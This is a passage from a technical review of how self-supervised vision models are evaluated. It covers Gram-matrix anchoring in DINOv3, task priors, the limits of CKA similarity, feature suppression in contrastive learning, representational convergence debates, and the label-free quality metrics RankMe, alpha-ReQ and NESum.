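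ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but segmentation performance peaked at about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level. To look for the cause, Siméoni and colleagues measured how similar one patch's vector was to every other patch vector in the image. At 200,000 steps, the similar patches were those that belonged together. By 600,000, many unrelated patches had become similar too. The patch vectors had also moved closer to the class token, which suggests that they held more information about the whole image and less about their own location.

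To repair this, they added a loss that holds the pattern of similarities in place. Let X be a table with one row for each patch, where each row is the patch's vector scaled to length one. Then XXᵀ, called the Gram matrix, lists the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the Gram matrix of the network in training (S) and that of an earlier checkpoint with better patch features (G). The vectors themselves may move as long as their similarities stay the same.

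The repair worked even though it started only after a million steps. In the better version, which feeds larger images to the earlier checkpoint, segmentation on the ADE20k dataset rose from 50.3 to 55.7 mIoU, and depth error fell from 0.307 to 0.281. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%, so anyone choosing between the two networks by that measure would have kept the unrepaired one.

This is good evidence for testing on more tasks, because a single segmentation score was enough to expose the damage. Label-free estimators for dense features now exist as well. Later work has taken the finding for granted. *HERO* (2026), which describes a model for microscope images of tissue, uses the same loss and takes its earlier checkpoint from before the patch features began to degrade. The trade-off can also go the other way. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) presents a model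 trained with an emphasis on boundaries. The model reaches 86.3% on ImageNet, behind the largest DINOv3 model, but compares well with it on dense tasks.

However, "dense tasks" may be too broad a category. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the standard loss with a version that takes its target similarities from a DINO model. In a medium-sized vision transformer, the DINO version greatly improved correspondence but had small and mixed effects on how well a probe could read the appearance of a patch. In a larger transformer, it made appearance easier to read in the deep layers but didn't reliably improve correspondence. Averaging scores over dense tasks could hide both results.

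### A distribution over tasks

If each new task can reveal something the previous ones missed, a natural next step is to average over all tasks. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, try to compute this average without collecting any labels.

They describe a task by which images share a label. For N images, let G be an N × N table with a 1 where images i and j have the same label and a 0 where they don't. The names of the classes drop out, which is fine, since a linear probe doesn't depend on them either. A reference network then supplies a second table K, in which K_ij is the similarity of the two images according to its features. The probability of a task is

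μ(G) ∝ exp(Tr(GK)/T),

where Tr(GK) adds up the similarities of all pairs that share a label, and T is a temperature. A task is likely if it groups images that the reference network places close together.

This form is easy to calculate with because each pair of images shares a label independently of the others, with probability σ(K_ij/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For example, two images with a similarity K_ij of 0.03 share a label in 95% of tasks at a temperature T of 0.01, and in 51% at a temperature of 1.

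To score another model, Patel and Balestriero take its own table of similarities, M, and measure how well it agrees with the task by Tr(MG). The mean and the variance over all tasks are

mean = Σ M_ij σ(K_ij/T),

variance = Σ M_ij² σ(K_ij/T)(1 − σ(K_ij/T)).

The mean is high if the model represents the same pairs as similar that the reference network does, and the variance measures how much the result depends on which task is sampled. Both can be computed without training a probe.

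Independent pairs can contradict each other. Image 1 may share a label with image 2, and image 2 with image 3, while images 1 and 3 have different labels. For tests with actual probes, Patel and Balestriero therefore used an approximate method that labels images one at a time and favours the label whose images are most similar to the new one, counting only images already labelled. They tested 33 models on two-class tasks made this way. Models with higher average accuracy also varied less from task to task. The formulas showed the same trend but did not match probe accuracy exactly.

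The larger problem is that a model's score depends on the reference network. The main test used an EfficientNet, a type of convolutional network, as the reference, and EfficientNets scored highest, ahead of newer vision transformers. Patel and Balestriero also found that a model's mean is generally higher when the model itself is the reference. A high score may therefore show little more than that a model resembles the reference.

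### Why some choice of tasks is unavoidable

It would be nice to avoid this by giving every possible task the same weight. Unfortunately, all models then get the same score. Take a probe that has finished training and has to label two new images as A or B. If every labelling is equally likely, the labels in the training set contain no information about the new ones. Suppose the probe answers A for the first image and B for the second:

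| True labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1 |
| A, B | 2 |
| B, A | 0 |
| B, B | 1 |

The average is one correct answer out of two. Any other pair of answers gives the same average, and the fraction stays at one half for any number of images. With C equally likely classes, the average accuracy is 1/C, so DINOv3 and a network with random weights would score the same.

The formulas above give the same result. As the temperature rises, σ(K_ij/T) approaches ½ for every pair, so the mean approaches half the sum of all the entries of M. Patel and Balestriero centre their tables, which makes that sum zero for every model.

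An average over tasks can separate models only if some tasks count for more than others, and any list of benchmarks has such weights, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. These weights can change which model ranks higher. In the scores from Ericsson and colleagues, SwAV averaged 78.0 on many-shot classification and 50.7 on detection with a frozen backbone, while SimCLR-v2 averaged 75.1 and 55.0. If both kinds of task count equally, SimCLR-v2 wins by 65.0 to 64.3. If classification makes up four fifths of the list, SwAV wins by 72.5 to 71.0. SwAV leads once classification has more than about 60% of the weight. Kotar and colleagues note that most common vision tasks are semantic tasks on whole images, so a list of popular benchmarks will favour models like SwAV.

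Averages are still useful, but a model that is "good on average" is always good for some particular mixture of uses. Someone who builds software for farms knows roughly which tasks will come up and can weight them accordingly.

### What a complete list of scores would contain

Testing on more tasks fixes the problem of narrow coverage, and in one sense enough tasks would miss nothing. Patel and Balestriero proved that the lowest squared error a linear probe can reach on its N training images depends on the features only through an N × N table of how the features relate the images to each other. The errors on enough two-class tasks would determine the whole table, and the table determines the features on those images, up to changes that a linear probe can undo. Recovering the table would take every task of the form "this image against the rest" and "these two images against the rest", or about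 800 billion tasks for ImageNet.

But nobody would need to run those tasks, because the table can be calculated directly from the features. The table contains the same information as the features in another form and is no easier to understand. Almost none of the tasks have names, so we learn nothing about shape, colour or texture from a model doing well on "images 17 and 402 against the rest".

Named tasks describe what a model can do, but a good score can still come from a background cue, such as the grass behind cows. For example, a probe could estimate depth in indoor photographs partly from a patch's height in the image, since the floor at the bottom is usually nearest. Testing on a second indoor dataset would not reveal this, because the same cue would work there.

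Even after testing on 40 tasks, Ericsson and colleagues needed a different method to find out what information the features had kept, so they reconstructed images from them. The reconstructions showed a difference in colour that none of the 40 scores had indicated. The self-supervised models gave much poorer colours than the supervised one, probably because their training distorts colour so heavily.

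## Networks with similar accuracy but different features

Self-supervised networks differed from a supervised one with respect to colour, although none of 40 scores had revealed this. Networks with equal accuracy can still differ in such ways. Two linear probes that are both right 75% of the time may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. Even two probes that give identical answers could rely on different properties, one on the animal and the other on the grass.

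Researchers compare two networks' features by giving both networks the same set of images and checking which images have similar vectors in each network. Comparing the vectors number by number doesn't help, because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary. Coordinate 5 of one network has no special connection to coordinate 5 of the other, and the two vectors may not have the same length.

### Centred kernel alignment

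*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced the usual measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take the features of n images from both networks, and subtract from each feature its average over the images. Let X and Y be the resulting tables, with one row per image. K = XXᵀ then lists the inner product of every pair of images in the first network, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. In its common linear form, the score is

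CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

which is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each treated as one long list. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating the feature space or multiplying all features by the same number doesn't change it.

For a small example, take a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Code shape as 1 or −1, and colour likewise. Three imaginary networks output these features:

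| Network | Features | Linear probe for shape | Linear probe for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × shape, 1 × colour | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1 × shape, 3 × colour | 100% | 100% |
| C | 3 × shape | 100% | 50% |

Because shape and colour are uncorrelated in these four images, CKA is the cosine between the squared multipliers, which are (9, 1) for A, (1, 9) for B and (9, 0) for C. It is 18/82, or 0.22, between A and B, and 9/√82, or 0.99, between A and C. CKA mostly measures agreement on whatever varies most, so it is low for A and B even though they contain the same information, and almost 1 for A and C even though C has lost colour completely.

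A single image can also have a large effect on CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment with two identical copies of a set of features. Moving one image's vector in one copy lowered CKA almost to zero, although the classes remained as easy to separate as before.

High scores can also arise by chance. Linear CKA between two unrelated sets of random features, each with d coordinates, averages about d/(n + d) on n images. With 2,048 coordinates and 1,024 images, that is two thirds. Some versions correct for this, but *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that variants of CKA give different values on the same data, so scores from two papers may not be comparable.

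CKA also poorly predicts how networks behave on corrupted images. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared networks that differed only in their random seed. For each of 16 kinds of image corruption, the rank correlation between the networks' differences in CKA and in accuracy was between −0.15 and 0.16.

### Self-supervised and supervised networks, layer by layer

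In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare SimCLR with training on labels. They trained three ResNet-50 networks each way on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and compared their layers on 10,000 test photographs. Each block in a ResNet computes a correction and adds it to the features it receives. After the first few layers, the corrections differed between the two kinds of network, but the resulting features stayed similar through the middle of the network. In the last group of blocks, the resulting features quickly diverged too.

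Linear probe accuracy did not reveal this difference, because it rose steadily from layer to layer in both kinds of network, even where their features diverged. To examine those layers, Grigg and colleagues altered every test image in two different ways and computed CKA between the features of the two versions. The versions became much more similar in SimCLR's last layers, as its loss trains them to be, but only slightly more similar in the supervised network's. The supervised network's features instead moved rapidly towards an arrangement in which images are similar only if they share a class. SimCLR's features moved towards it more slowly.

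The similarity in the middle layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shared architecture can produce a high CKA on its own and Grigg and colleagues didn't include untrained networks. Among the language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), CKA was 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones. The divergence in the last layers is better supported, because the tests with altered images and with classes also separate the two kinds of network there.

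*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) tested the same pairing by stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer and checks whether the combination still classifies images well. It did with either SimCLR or the supervised network at the bottom, even though by CKA the two differed more than two supervised networks with different starting weights. The paper concludes that the features differ only in directions irrelevant to classification. That is probably true for ten classes of small photographs, but those directions could still encode an image's colour or orientation, and a test scored by classification accuracy can't detect that.

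### An easy feature can crowd out the others

Even two networks trained by the same method can learn different features if their training images offer different easy cues. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) called this effect feature suppression. In one experiment, they placed two handwritten digits on a 112 by 112 pixel canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other the same size or larger. They pretrained a small ResNet on these images and then trained linear probes to recognise single digits of each size.

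| Width of the larger digit | SimCLR, larger digit (%) | SimCLR, small digit (%) | Supervised, small digit (%) | Untrained, small digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 16.5 |
| 50 pixels | 99.0 | 87.5 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 60 pixels | 99.1 | 24.9 | 99.1 | 16.6 |
| 80 pixels | 99.4 | 20.3 | 99.0 | 16.5 |

The first and last SimCLR networks perform similarly on the larger digit, but on the small digit the last one is hardly better than an untrained network. Testing only the larger digit would miss this difference. Lowering the temperature in the loss helped somewhat, raising the worst result from 20.3% to 39.9%.

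The contrastive loss causes this because it only requires the network to pick an image's partner out of a batch. Once one feature is enough to identify the partner, learning others reduces the loss very little. To show this, Chen, Luo and Li added channels containing a random number to each image and kept the number the same in both views. Twenty random bits give about a million possible numbers, so two images in a batch of 1,024 would almost never share one, and the number alone would identify the partner. In practice, a few bits were enough to ruin the features, on handwritten digits as well as on photographs. The bits had far less effect on a variational autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct its input and cannot do so from the random number alone.

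Another experiment used ImageNet photographs overlaid with handwritten digits. As the number of distinct digits in the training set grew, SimCLR's features became better for reading digits and much worse for recognising objects. The accuracy of a supervised network barely changed.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proved that, in an idealised setting, a network can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss whether it separates images by any given feature or ignores that feature, so the loss doesn't determine which features the network learns.

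Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic and that they worked mostly with SimCLR and MoCo. But colour has a similar effect in ordinary photographs, which is why SimCLR has to distort it. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) extends the problem to networks like CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and notes that few methods address it directly. DINOv2 and DINOv3 may be less affected because their masked-patch task requires information about every part of an image, but the digit experiments did not test losses that combine this task with others.

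### Shape and texture

The training method also affects which properties a probe relies on, even when models are pretrained on the same photographs. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the contrastive model MoCo v3 with SimMIM, which learns by filling in masked patches. Both were vision transformers of the same size, pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

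Stylized ImageNet contains photographs with altered textures and unchanged shapes. On these images, a linear probe on MoCo's features relied on shape more than a supervised network did, while a probe on SimMIM's features relied more on texture. Fine-grained random noise damages texture more than outlines, and it lowered SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo's, which is consistent with this difference.

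The likely reason is how the patches exchange information. In a vision transformer, each patch collects information from other patches through a step called attention. In MoCo's later layers, every patch collected information from nearly the same places, usually along the outline of the object. This helps the model tell images apart but makes the patch vectors within an image similar. In SimMIM, each patch collected information mainly from nearby patches. DINO's attention resembled MoCo's, and MAE's resembled SimMIM's.

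A test on stylised images shows what a probe relies on, but the features may also contain shape information that the probe doesn't use. However, the probe doesn't fully explain the results, because Park and colleagues saw the same preferences after fine-tuning the networks.

The division of models into view-matching and masked-prediction families is now partly out of date. Park and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the two losses gave better linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy than either loss alone, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 also combine the two. Even with both losses, DINOv3's patch vectors still grew too similar late in training. Masked models also differ from one another. MAE and MaskFeat, for instance, had very different results on indoor depth.

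### The case for convergence

These differences may be typical of weak or narrowly trained networks and may fade as networks improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and losses, and even networks trained on text instead of images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that few sets of features can serve many tasks at once, so training on more data and more tasks leaves a network fewer options. It also argues that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and that deep networks tend to find simple ones. On this view, SimCLR's failure on the small digit would result from a training task that was too easy.

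Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Suppose a contrastive learner trains on pairs of observations a and b that occur close together in time. With enough data and capacity, its features f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

so two things have similar vectors if they occur together more often than chance. If each event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, the probabilities are the same for images and text, and both learners arrive at the same table of similarities. Real photographs and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues concede that a picture can hardly convey a belief in free speech, and that networks can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information.

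One study measured convergence among 78 vision models by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of 1,000 photographs of places, it found the 10 most similar photographs according to each model. The score for a pair of models is the share of these neighbours that their two lists have in common, averaged over all the photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more neighbours in common with each other.

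They then ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the captions through language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the neighbours of a caption matched the neighbours of its image. More detailed captions raised the overlap further.

Sixty of the 78 vision models compared were ResNets with contrastive training, many trained on synthetic images, while most of the strong models had learned from natural photographs. Differences in training images may therefore explain why the weak models differed from each other. The result also depends on the measure of similarity. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend even among vision models, and they rejected it as too strict because it also counts the exact similarity of unrelated things. The overlap between images and text reached only 0.16, where 0.01 is chance and 1 is perfect,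 and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### How much convergence survives closer measurement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison of images and text with a correction for chance. They repeatedly shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched images, recomputed the score each time, and used roughly the 95th percentile of the results, c, as the new zero point. The calibrated score is (score − c)/(1 − c), or zero if that is negative. Chance scores rise with a network's width, as the formula d/(n + d) suggests, and with its depth, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers.

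Before calibration, linear CKA between language and vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration lowered this correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question the first half of that result. They show that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of each network, calibration did not change the trend's direction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on their overall arrangement of images.

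There is more agreement that the structure shared between images and text is coarse. In a set of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may be nearest only because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched up to 15 million images, and the overlap between the neighbours chosen by DINOv2 and by a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photo of a car, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap remained stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. The paper concludes that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. Pairs of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept their overlap in the larger collections, so the hypothesis is better supported for vision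 models alone.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement on a larger scale using minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Stronger models' trees shared more links, even after calibration, but this trend flattened when the links' lengths also had to match. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence beyond neighbour overlap.

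For vision models, the broadest comparison is *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which computed CKA between 64 models on 23 datasets. Grouping the models by similarity separated them more clearly by training objective than by architecture, model size or amount of data. This suggests that scale does not make the choice of objective unimportant. Models with similar features had similar accuracy on natural images from a single domain, but the correlation was low on specialised images such as tissue samples.

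### Whether accuracy could stand in for content

If the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, all sufficiently accurate networks would have the same features. Accuracy would then show that a network has these features, but not what they represent. Researchers would still need to examine one network by other means, for example by using network dissection to build a concept profile, as they have for 13 models. The result would then apply to all the others.

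Agreement between networks cannot replace examining their features. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that, without a further criterion for what a representation is about, similar features may reflect a spurious correlation. For example, if most photographs of cows show grass, many networks could rely on grass to recognize cows, and their features would agree closely.

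The similarity measured so far is also too weak to assume that findings about one network apply to another. Network C in the first table has a CKA of 0.99 with network A, yet its features contain no colour information. Neighbour overlap can miss a similar loss if the missing property has little influence on which images are closest. Comparing class tokens would not reveal the damage to DINOv3's patch vectors, and comparing networks on new images would not reveal that one had memorised some of its training photographs.

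A low similarity score between two equally accurate networks is still a good reason to look more closely, even if the cause is only a difference in scale, as with A and B. A high score is much less informative. Training a probe for the small digit on each network is a better way to find out whether both represent it.

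## Effective rank: RankMe and the spectrum of the features

A probe for the small digit needs images with that digit labelled, and many image collections have no labels. Such collections are the main reason for self-supervised learning, but Garrido and colleagues note that settings cannot be chosen on them in the usual way, by linear-probe accuracy. The training loss is a poor substitute. An artificial label, such as the rotation of an image, needs no human annotation, but it is a fair test only if pretraining did not teach the network to ignore rotation.

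RankMe estimates how many directions the embeddings of the training images occupy. It needs no extra training and takes only a couple of minutes to compute.

### Counting directions

Let Z be a table of embeddings with one row for each of N images and one column for each of K coordinates. The singular value decomposition of Z finds perpendicular directions in the embedding space and gives each a singular value σ, which is large if the embeddings extend far along that direction. If every column of Z averages zero, σ² is proportional to the variance of the embeddings along that direction. The spectrum is the list of singular values from largest to smallest.

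The ordinary rank of Z is the number of singular values above zero. This is a bad measure for real embeddings, because rounding errors make almost every singular value slightly positive, and a direction with hardly any variation counts as much as the largest one. RankMe uses a smooth version that Roy and Vetterli introduced in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for signal processing. It first turns the singular values into shares and then takes the exponential of their entropy:

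pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ,

RankMe = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ).

(In practice, Garrido and colleagues add a tiny constant to each share.) Suppose there are four singular values, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is

0.5 log 2 + 0.25 log 4 + 2 × 0.125 log 8 = 1.75 log 2 ≈ 1.21.

RankMe is therefore 2^1.75, or about 3.36, while the ordinary rank is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the ordinary rank would still be 4, but RankMe would be 1.18.

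Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction, and it equals the ordinary rank only if all the non-zero singular values are the same. Rotating the features or multiplying them all by the same number does not change it.

Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images for each estimate, although 10,000 were enough to reach 95% of the final value for SimCLR and VICReg. In *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023) found that RankMe comes out too low when the sample is too small, so a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same number of images.

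### From rank to accuracy

The argument for RankMe starts with a limit on what a linear probe can do. Let Y be the table of correct answers, with one row per image, one column per class, and a 1 in the column of the right class. A linear probe multiplies Z by a table of weights and adds a constant to each column. Multiplication cannot create new directions, so the rank of the probe's output P is at most the rank of Z plus one. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem then says how close an output of rank R can come to the correct answers:

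‖Y − P‖² ≥ Σ σᵣ(Y)², summed over all r > R.

With 1,000 equally common classes, Y has 1,000 equal singular values. A rank-100 output can match at most 100 of the corresponding directions, so at least 90% of the total squared error remains.

Cover's theorem is a similar result for classification. It gives the number of ways to label a set of points with two classes so that a flat boundary can separate them. Ten points have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible labellings. If the points are in no special arrangement, a straight line in a plane can separate 92 of these, a flat boundary in five dimensions can separate 764, and one in nine dimensions can separate all of them.

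Garrido and colleagues conclude that the highest training accuracy a linear probe can reach rises with the rank of the embeddings. For classification, they expect this benefit to stop once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

However, a developer wants to know about test accuracy, usually on other datasets, and will use the representations rather than the embeddings. To get from one to the other, the argument needs three assumptions:

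- Linear probes do not overfit, so a model with higher training accuracy also has higher test accuracy.
- If one model's embeddings give higher accuracy than another's, so do its representations.
- If one model's embeddings have a higher rank on the pretraining images, they also have a higher rank on the images of the later task.

No theorem guarantees any of these, so Garrido and colleagues tested them experimentally. Training and test accuracy were highly correlated, and accuracy on embeddings and on representations almost always rose together. Ranks on ImageNet and on other datasets had a linear correlation above 0.99, though the pattern was less clear for Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs that overlaps little with ImageNet.

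### What the theorems leave unproved

Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. "Necessary" overstates the mathematical result, because the first theorem bounds squared error, and a probe can classify perfectly despite a large squared error.

For example, suppose each of 1,000 classes forms a tight cluster, and the clusters are evenly spaced around a circle. The features have rank 2, so at least 99.7% of the squared error remains. But a linear classifier can get every image right if each class's weights point towards its own cluster, because the score for a class is then highest at that cluster. The gaps between classes would be so small that a little noise would ruin the result. Real networks certainly need more than two directions, but how many they need has to be found by experiment.

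Both theorems are about ordinary rank, so applying them to RankMe, which measures effective rank, requires a further step. The theorems give the same limits for four equal shares as for shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, but RankMe is 4 in the first case and 1.18 in the second.

Cover's theorem shows that a higher rank makes more labellings of the training set separable, but not that a higher rank is sufficient for good accuracy on new images. Most of those labellings are arbitrary and unrelated to what the images show, and no probe can predict such labels for new images better than chance.

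### Choosing settings without labels

The main evidence for RankMe is therefore empirical. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with ResNet-50 backbones for 100 passes through ImageNet, using SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO. They then trained linear probes on ImageNet and ten other datasets, which included plants and animals, scenes, satellite images, cars and a counting task.

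Within each method, higher-rank embeddings generally went with higher accuracy. To test RankMe as a way to choose settings, the team varied one setting at a time and kept the model with the highest RankMe score, or the first to reach that score if several tied. They compared this model with the one chosen by an "oracle", which picked the model with the highest accuracy on ImageNet's labelled validation images. Some of the ImageNet accuracies appear below, with the average of all the candidates calculated from the published results.

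| Setting varied | Chosen with labels (%) | Chosen with RankMe (%) | Average of all candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| VICReg, invariance weight | 68.2 | 67.9 | 67.1 |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.1 |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5 | 67.1 | 65.8 |

Over all nine such comparisons, choosing by RankMe lost an average of about 0.4 points on ImageNet, and about the same averaged over the eleven datasets. This is a good result for a method that uses no labels, but it is somewhat less impressive next to the last column, because picking a VICReg invariance weight at random would lose only about one point. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, call this kind of test somewhat contrived, since all the other settings are fixed at well-tuned values.

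The averages also hide some larger losses. For VICReg's covariance weight, RankMe selected 16, the largest value tried. The resulting model was 51.1% accurate on Stanford Cars, compared with 55.7% for the oracle's choice and 58.9% for a weight of 1. Food101, one of the eleven datasets, contributed nothing to the comparison because nearly every model scored 75.0% on it. Even models that differed by more than 30 points on ImageNet got this score, so the evaluation was probably at fault.

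Results were mixed when the team pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 plant and animal species, instead of ImageNet. When they used RankMe to choose VICReg's covariance weight, the selected model scored 36.9% on iNaturalist, compared with 37.0% for the best model, and did slightly better than that model on the other datasets. When they used RankMe to choose SimCLR's temperature, the selected model scored 27.1% on iNaturalist, compared with 28.6% for the best model, and averaged 57.3% on the other datasets, compared with 58.2%.

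The theory does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the backbone, but RankMe often worked for fine-tuned models too. For object detection with VICReg, it selected the best of the candidate models, which the ImageNet oracle did not. It did poorly at selecting SimCLR's temperature for fine-tuning on 1% of the ImageNet labels, where the model it selected scored 30.9% and the best model scored 34.6%. The ImageNet oracle did little better, at 31.3%.

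### Why RankMe applies within one method

Garrido and colleagues warn that RankMe should be used only to compare runs of the same method, because factors other than rank also affect performance. In their experiments, SimCLR produced embeddings of lower rank than VICReg, but the best models from the two methods had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 68.5% for SimCLR and 68.6% for VICReg.

A test on networks trained with labels supports the warning. Tsitsulin and colleagues computed RankMe and other label-free measures for more than 1,000 such networks, with many architectures, and found that RankMe did not predict their ImageNet accuracy. Dividing RankMe by the number of features, to account for differences in network width, did not help.

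The warning rules out using such a measure to choose among models available for download, which many people would want to do. Public models also usually come without their projectors, so users can't compute RankMe on the embeddings, as Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) note in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. In their test of 260 models, they had to compute it on the representations instead. The rotation test on SimCLR showed that the two vectors can contain quite different information.

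### The slope of the spectrum: α-ReQ

RankMe treats a flatter spectrum as better without limit. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, argue that a spectrum can also be too flat. They sort the variances λ along the different directions from largest to smallest and fit a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α).

When α is 0, all directions have the same variance. When α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and when α is 2, it has a hundredth. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with a slope of −α, so fitting a line gives an estimate of α. The ideal value is close to 1.

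Part of the motivation comes from recordings of the primary visual cortex in mice and macaques, a brain area that animals use for many different tasks. The spectrum of these recordings decays with a slope near 1. Another part is a theorem about linear regression with infinitely many random features. If the spectrum follows a power law, a model that fits noisy training data perfectly will still predict new data well only if α is 1.

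Real networks have finitely many features, so Agrawal and colleagues proved two further results. With N training examples, the time that gradient descent needs to fit a linear probe grows like N^α, so a steep spectrum (large α) makes the probe slower to fit. Their upper bound on the probe's test error also rises as α falls, but this is a weaker case against flat spectra, because a higher upper bound doesn't mean that the error itself is higher.

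Their experiments measured α in different layers of nine networks and compared it with the accuracy of linear probes on STL10, a set of object photographs. Among layers with α above 1, the correlation between α and accuracy was −0.92. But deeper layers had both higher accuracy and an α closer to 1, so depth may explain much of this correlation. The comparison of models trained with Barlow Twins, a method similar to VICReg, is more useful. Across many settings, α tracked test accuracy well, while the training loss did not. Measuring α on ImageNet took about 4 minutes, compared with 58 for a linear probe.

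Their procedure for selecting models saves time, but it still needs some labels, so it does not help when a dataset has none. It starts by accepting any positive α, then trains linear probes on the models inside the accepted range and uses the accuracies to narrow that range for later models.

### Where the power law fails

When Garrido and colleagues tried α-ReQ on their own models, accuracy did not tend to rise as α approached 1. With α measured on the embeddings, lower values tended to be better, which agrees with RankMe. α-ReQ made its worst choice when used to set VICReg's learning rate. It selected a model with an ImageNet accuracy of 36.2% on its embeddings, while the oracle and RankMe both selected one with 59.7%.

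This comparison is a little unfair, since Agrawal and colleagues designed α-ReQ for representations. The spectrum of a collapsed model's embeddings has a plateau and then a steep drop, which a straight line fits badly. But selecting the learning rate with α-ReQ also worked poorly when the test used representations, giving 59.5% against the oracle's 68.6%.

Another apparent failure came from using α-ReQ to choose SimCLR's weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's weights small. The resulting model scored 32.3% on ImageNet instead of 68.3%, but it averaged 68.6% on the other ten datasets, compared with 68.8% for the oracle's choice. Features that bad at ImageNet would be unlikely to do so well on the other datasets, so the ImageNet probe was probably badly trained on this model, much as in the two conflicting reports on MoCo v2.

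Arputharaj and colleagues point out that the estimate of α also depends on which part of the spectrum the line is fitted to. For the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the variances are proportional to 16, 4, 1 and 1. Fitting only the first two gives an α of 2.0, while fitting the first three gives about 2.5. The fit is steadier with thousands of directions, but researchers still have to choose where it starts and ends. Arputharaj and colleagues leave out the first nine directions and the last 10%.

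NESum avoids fitting a line. It comes from *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) and divides the total variance by the largest variance:

NESum = Σᵢ λᵢ / λ₁.

In the same example, NESum is 22/16, or about 1.4. It depends only on the first direction's share of the total variance, so variances of 16, 6, 0 and 0 give the same result, even though two directions have no variance. In the test by Tsitsulin and colleagues, NESum was still one of the few measures that correlated with accuracy across the 1,000 networks.

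### A linear map that changes only the spectrum

All three measures share a weakness, which Thilak and colleagues mention briefly, in that a simple linear map can change the spectrum arbitrarily. For the earlier embeddings with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, stretching the second direction by a factor of 2 and the last two by a factor of 4 makes all the singular values equal and raises RankMe from 3.36 to 4. Shrinking the last three directions by a factor of 1,000 instead lowers it to about 1.01.

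Neither change affects what a linear probe can compute. Let A be the matrix that does the stretching. A probe with weights W on the original features gives the same output as one with weights A⁻¹W on the stretched features, because

(ZA)(A⁻¹W) = ZW.

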